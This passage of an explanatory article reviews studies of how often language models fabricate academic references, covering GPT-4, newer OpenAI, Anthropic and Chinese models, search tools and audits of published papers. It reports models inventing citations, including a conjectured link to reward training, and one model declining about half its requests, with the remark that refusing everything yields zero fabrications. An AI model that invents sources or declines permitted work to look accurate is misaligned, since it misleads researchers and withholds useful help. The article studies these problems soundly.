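| Chelli and colleagues | Trials of shoulder treatments | 40% | 29% |
| Lehr and colleagues | Influential psychology articles | 36% | 5% |

Some of these tasks are much easier to do from memory than others. Influential psychology articles probably appear many times in the training data, whereas few papers meet the criteria of a medical review, which specify the type of patient, the two treatments and a randomised design. Only 49% of the real papers GPT-4 gave Chelli and colleagues were randomised studies. Chelli and colleagues also tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept the version that produced more references, which may have raised both rates.

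The lower fabrication rate in GPT-4 could also be due to chance. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 of 139 references and GPT-4 fabricated 34 of 119. Even if the references are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 22 percentage points. The paper's very small P value comes from a comparison that also includes Google's chatbot Bard, which fabricated 91% of its references.

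The low GPT-4 fabrication rate in Lehr and colleagues' main results excludes references that ChatGPT warned might not be real. Such warnings accompanied 84% of GPT-4's fictional references but only 12% of GPT-3.5's. Including these references brings the rates to 39% for GPT-3.5 and 23% for GPT-4, which narrows the gap from 31 percentage points to 16. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from GPT-4 labelling its inventions, which is still useful to readers, rather than from inventing fewer references.

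### Small models and the matching rule

Naser's audit of ten models across four fields includes two pairs of older and newer models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. By Naser's main measure, OpenAI's newer model did far better than its predecessor, while Anthropic's did worse. All four models are small and cheap, so the results may not apply to the companies' best ones.

| Model | Citations given | Hallucinated, strict matching | Hallucinated, looser matching |
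|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser rule also accepts Naser's borderline matches. It is closer to Walters and Wilder's rule, and nearly all the borderline works he had checked were real. Using it doesn't change the direction of the result for either pair, but it shrinks OpenAI's improvement from 34 points to 7.

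Most of GPT-4o-mini's "hallucinated" citations were therefore probably real papers with garbled details. GPT-5-mini made far fewer such errors, which accounts for most of its lead under the strict rule. Naser writes that the improvement is larger than the one Walters and Wilder found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But even under the strict rule, the 34-point fall is slightly smaller than the 37-point fall they found.

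GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many citations as GPT-4o-mini in response to the same prompts. Under the looser rule, it produced 331 unmatched citations, about three quarters fewer than GPT-4o-mini's 1,305. The two Claude models produced similar totals, 1,490 and 1,559.

### Models that cite more

Other new models cite many more sources than their predecessors. In *ResearchMath-14K*, four pairs of older and newer Chinese models each attempted 90 research-level mathematics problems without internet access. An AI agent then searched the web for every paper, book or web page the models mentioned in their reasoning.

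| Older and newer model | Sources mentioned per answer | Fake sources per answer | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10% → 20% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5% → 14% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 22% → 21% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22% → 15% |

In all four pairs, the newer model gave more fake sources per answer, but the share of sources that were fake clearly rose in only two. Across the four pairs, the newer models mentioned 5.6 times as many sources as the older ones and 5.0 times as many fake sources.

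*ResearchMath-14K* suggests that this may be a side effect of training models to use search tools. Developers now often reward a model for supporting its claims with sources it has found. Without the tool, the model may keep citing and invent what it would otherwise have looked up. This is a conjecture, since the study didn't vary the training and the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways.

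These figures aren't comparable with Walters and Wilder's. The models in their study wrote bibliographies on request, whereas these models mentioned sources while attempting to solve problems. The mathematics was also highly specialised.

### The newest rates, and models that decline

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to cover the newest models with a published fabrication rate. Its models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, and the newest is probably Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, don't seem to have a published rate yet.

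Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. They searched four databases for each reference's title and counted the reference as fabricated if they found no matching paper. A reference with a real title but a wrong identifier did not count.

Across all models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated. The rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%, about twice GPT-4's rate in 2023, but this doesn't mean the 2026 models are worse, because the tasks differed. Walters and Wilder let ChatGPT choose which works to cite on a broad topic. Here each model had to supply a reference that had been removed from a technical passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. However, any real paper counted as real, even if it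 didn't suit the passage.

The lower rate for the 2026 models is only a rough sign of progress, because part of the gap could come from model size. The full set of 26 includes some very small models, such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98.4% of its citations.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. When it did give one, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of its responses and declined less than 3% of the time.

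| Per 100 requests, calculated from the published rates | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52 | fewer than 3 |
| Fabricated reference | 10 | 13 |
| Real reference, possibly with errors | 38 | at least 84 |

Sonnet 4.5 thus supplied more than twice as many real references, but also about three more fabricated ones. The comparison is approximate because Topaz and colleagues did not test every model on the same number of passages and responses. It still shows why a fabrication rate needs a stated denominator, since a model can reach zero fabrications by refusing every request.

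Models that were equally good at finding real papers also differed in how accurately they described them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references, meaning real papers with a working identifier, about equally often (78% and 77% of responses). But 55% of Opus 4.6's responses were correct in every field the researchers checked, compared with 20% of Sonnet 4.5's. No model did better than Opus 4.6 on this measure, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 48%. Sonnet 4.5 usually got the first author right but invented the co-authors.

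How often a model declines to give references depends on the request. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 20 questions about rosacea, a skin disease, with web search off, and then asked each for full citations to the external sources it had used. Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined in the biomedical test, gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT-5.2 gave references every time. In the answers where it invented references, between 18% and 50% of those listed were invented.

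The question assumed that the chatbots had consulted sources, but they had no search tool. The most accurate reply was probably that there were no sources to cite.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while looser prompts more often produced unsupported claims.

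### Models that can look references up

In an early test, GPT-4o with web search was no better at avoiding fabricated references than GPT-4 had been without it, although a model that can look up a paper shouldn't have to remember it. Buchanan's team gave GPT-4o their 2023 economics prompts in April 2025, and at least a third of the references were not real, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*. The model also cited websites such as Investopedia, although the prompt asked for published papers.

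*Hallucination as a User Error* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports one reader's objection that the test covered only GPT-4o, which the reader considered too weak to bother using. The objection is fair, since the test shows that adding search to a model doesn't guarantee real references, but not how well stronger models use search.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate in early 2026. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 the same 70 questions, based on American guidelines for orthopaedic surgery. It fabricated 195 (7.1%) of the 2,736 references it gave. Most answers contained no fabricated references, but one contained seven.

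Only 49% of the references were correct in all seven details checked, and 28 of the 350 answers (8%) had a completely correct list. The most common error was a wrong PubMed number, which Walters and Wilder don't list as a substantive error.

ChatGPT could search the web without being told to, but the students didn't record when it did, so it is hard to say how much search contributed. An earlier study of GPT-4o mini on one of the same guidelines found a fabrication rate of 7.9%. Bernstein and colleagues warn against treating the small difference between the studies as progress, because the prompts and search settings differed. Their definition of fabrication also includes studies that PubMed doesn't index, so a few of the 195 may exist.

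In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a larger test of commercial models with web search, but they checked web addresses, not bibliographic references. They classed an address as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were hallucinated.

Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their web addresses on average, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. That average mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and hallucinated 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, less than most of the models with ordinary search.

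Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct broken links before answering. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not determine whether another 10% to 20% of links worked, often because a site blocked automated visits. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

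Models fabricate least when they only have to choose from real records. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), 11 models picked references from a list they were given. On average, no more than 1.2% of any model's citations matched nothing on the list, and five models made no such errors. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 0.09%, compared with 21.3% for references it supplied from memory in the biomedical test. The tasks differ, but the size of the gap suggests that access to records now matters more than the choice among recent models.

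### Fabricated references in published papers

In 2023 Walters and Wilder cited work suggesting that fabricated citations were unlikely to reach final published articles. Later audits show that many do. In 2026 Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that they had audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and flagged thousands of references as suspected fabrications. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

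*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by a team led from Cornell University, found that hallucinated citations rose sharply after language models came into wide use. It estimated a much larger total, with 146,932 in 2025 alone. The audit also covers preprints, which authors post before peer review, so many of these citations may never reach a journal. Outside medicine, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

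These increases are compatible with a falling fabrication rate per citation because the number of fabricated references in print also depends on how many references authors take from chatbots and how many they check. Suppose authors copy 1,000 references, without checking them, from a model that fabricates 55%, and later copy 10,000 from one that fabricates 18%. The number of fabricated references would rise from 550 to 1,800.

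Chatbot use has become common. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Better models may also make authors less careful, though the audits didn't test this. The audits also can't identify which models produced the fabricated references, so they are evidence of what authors and journals let through, not of whether any particular model has improved.
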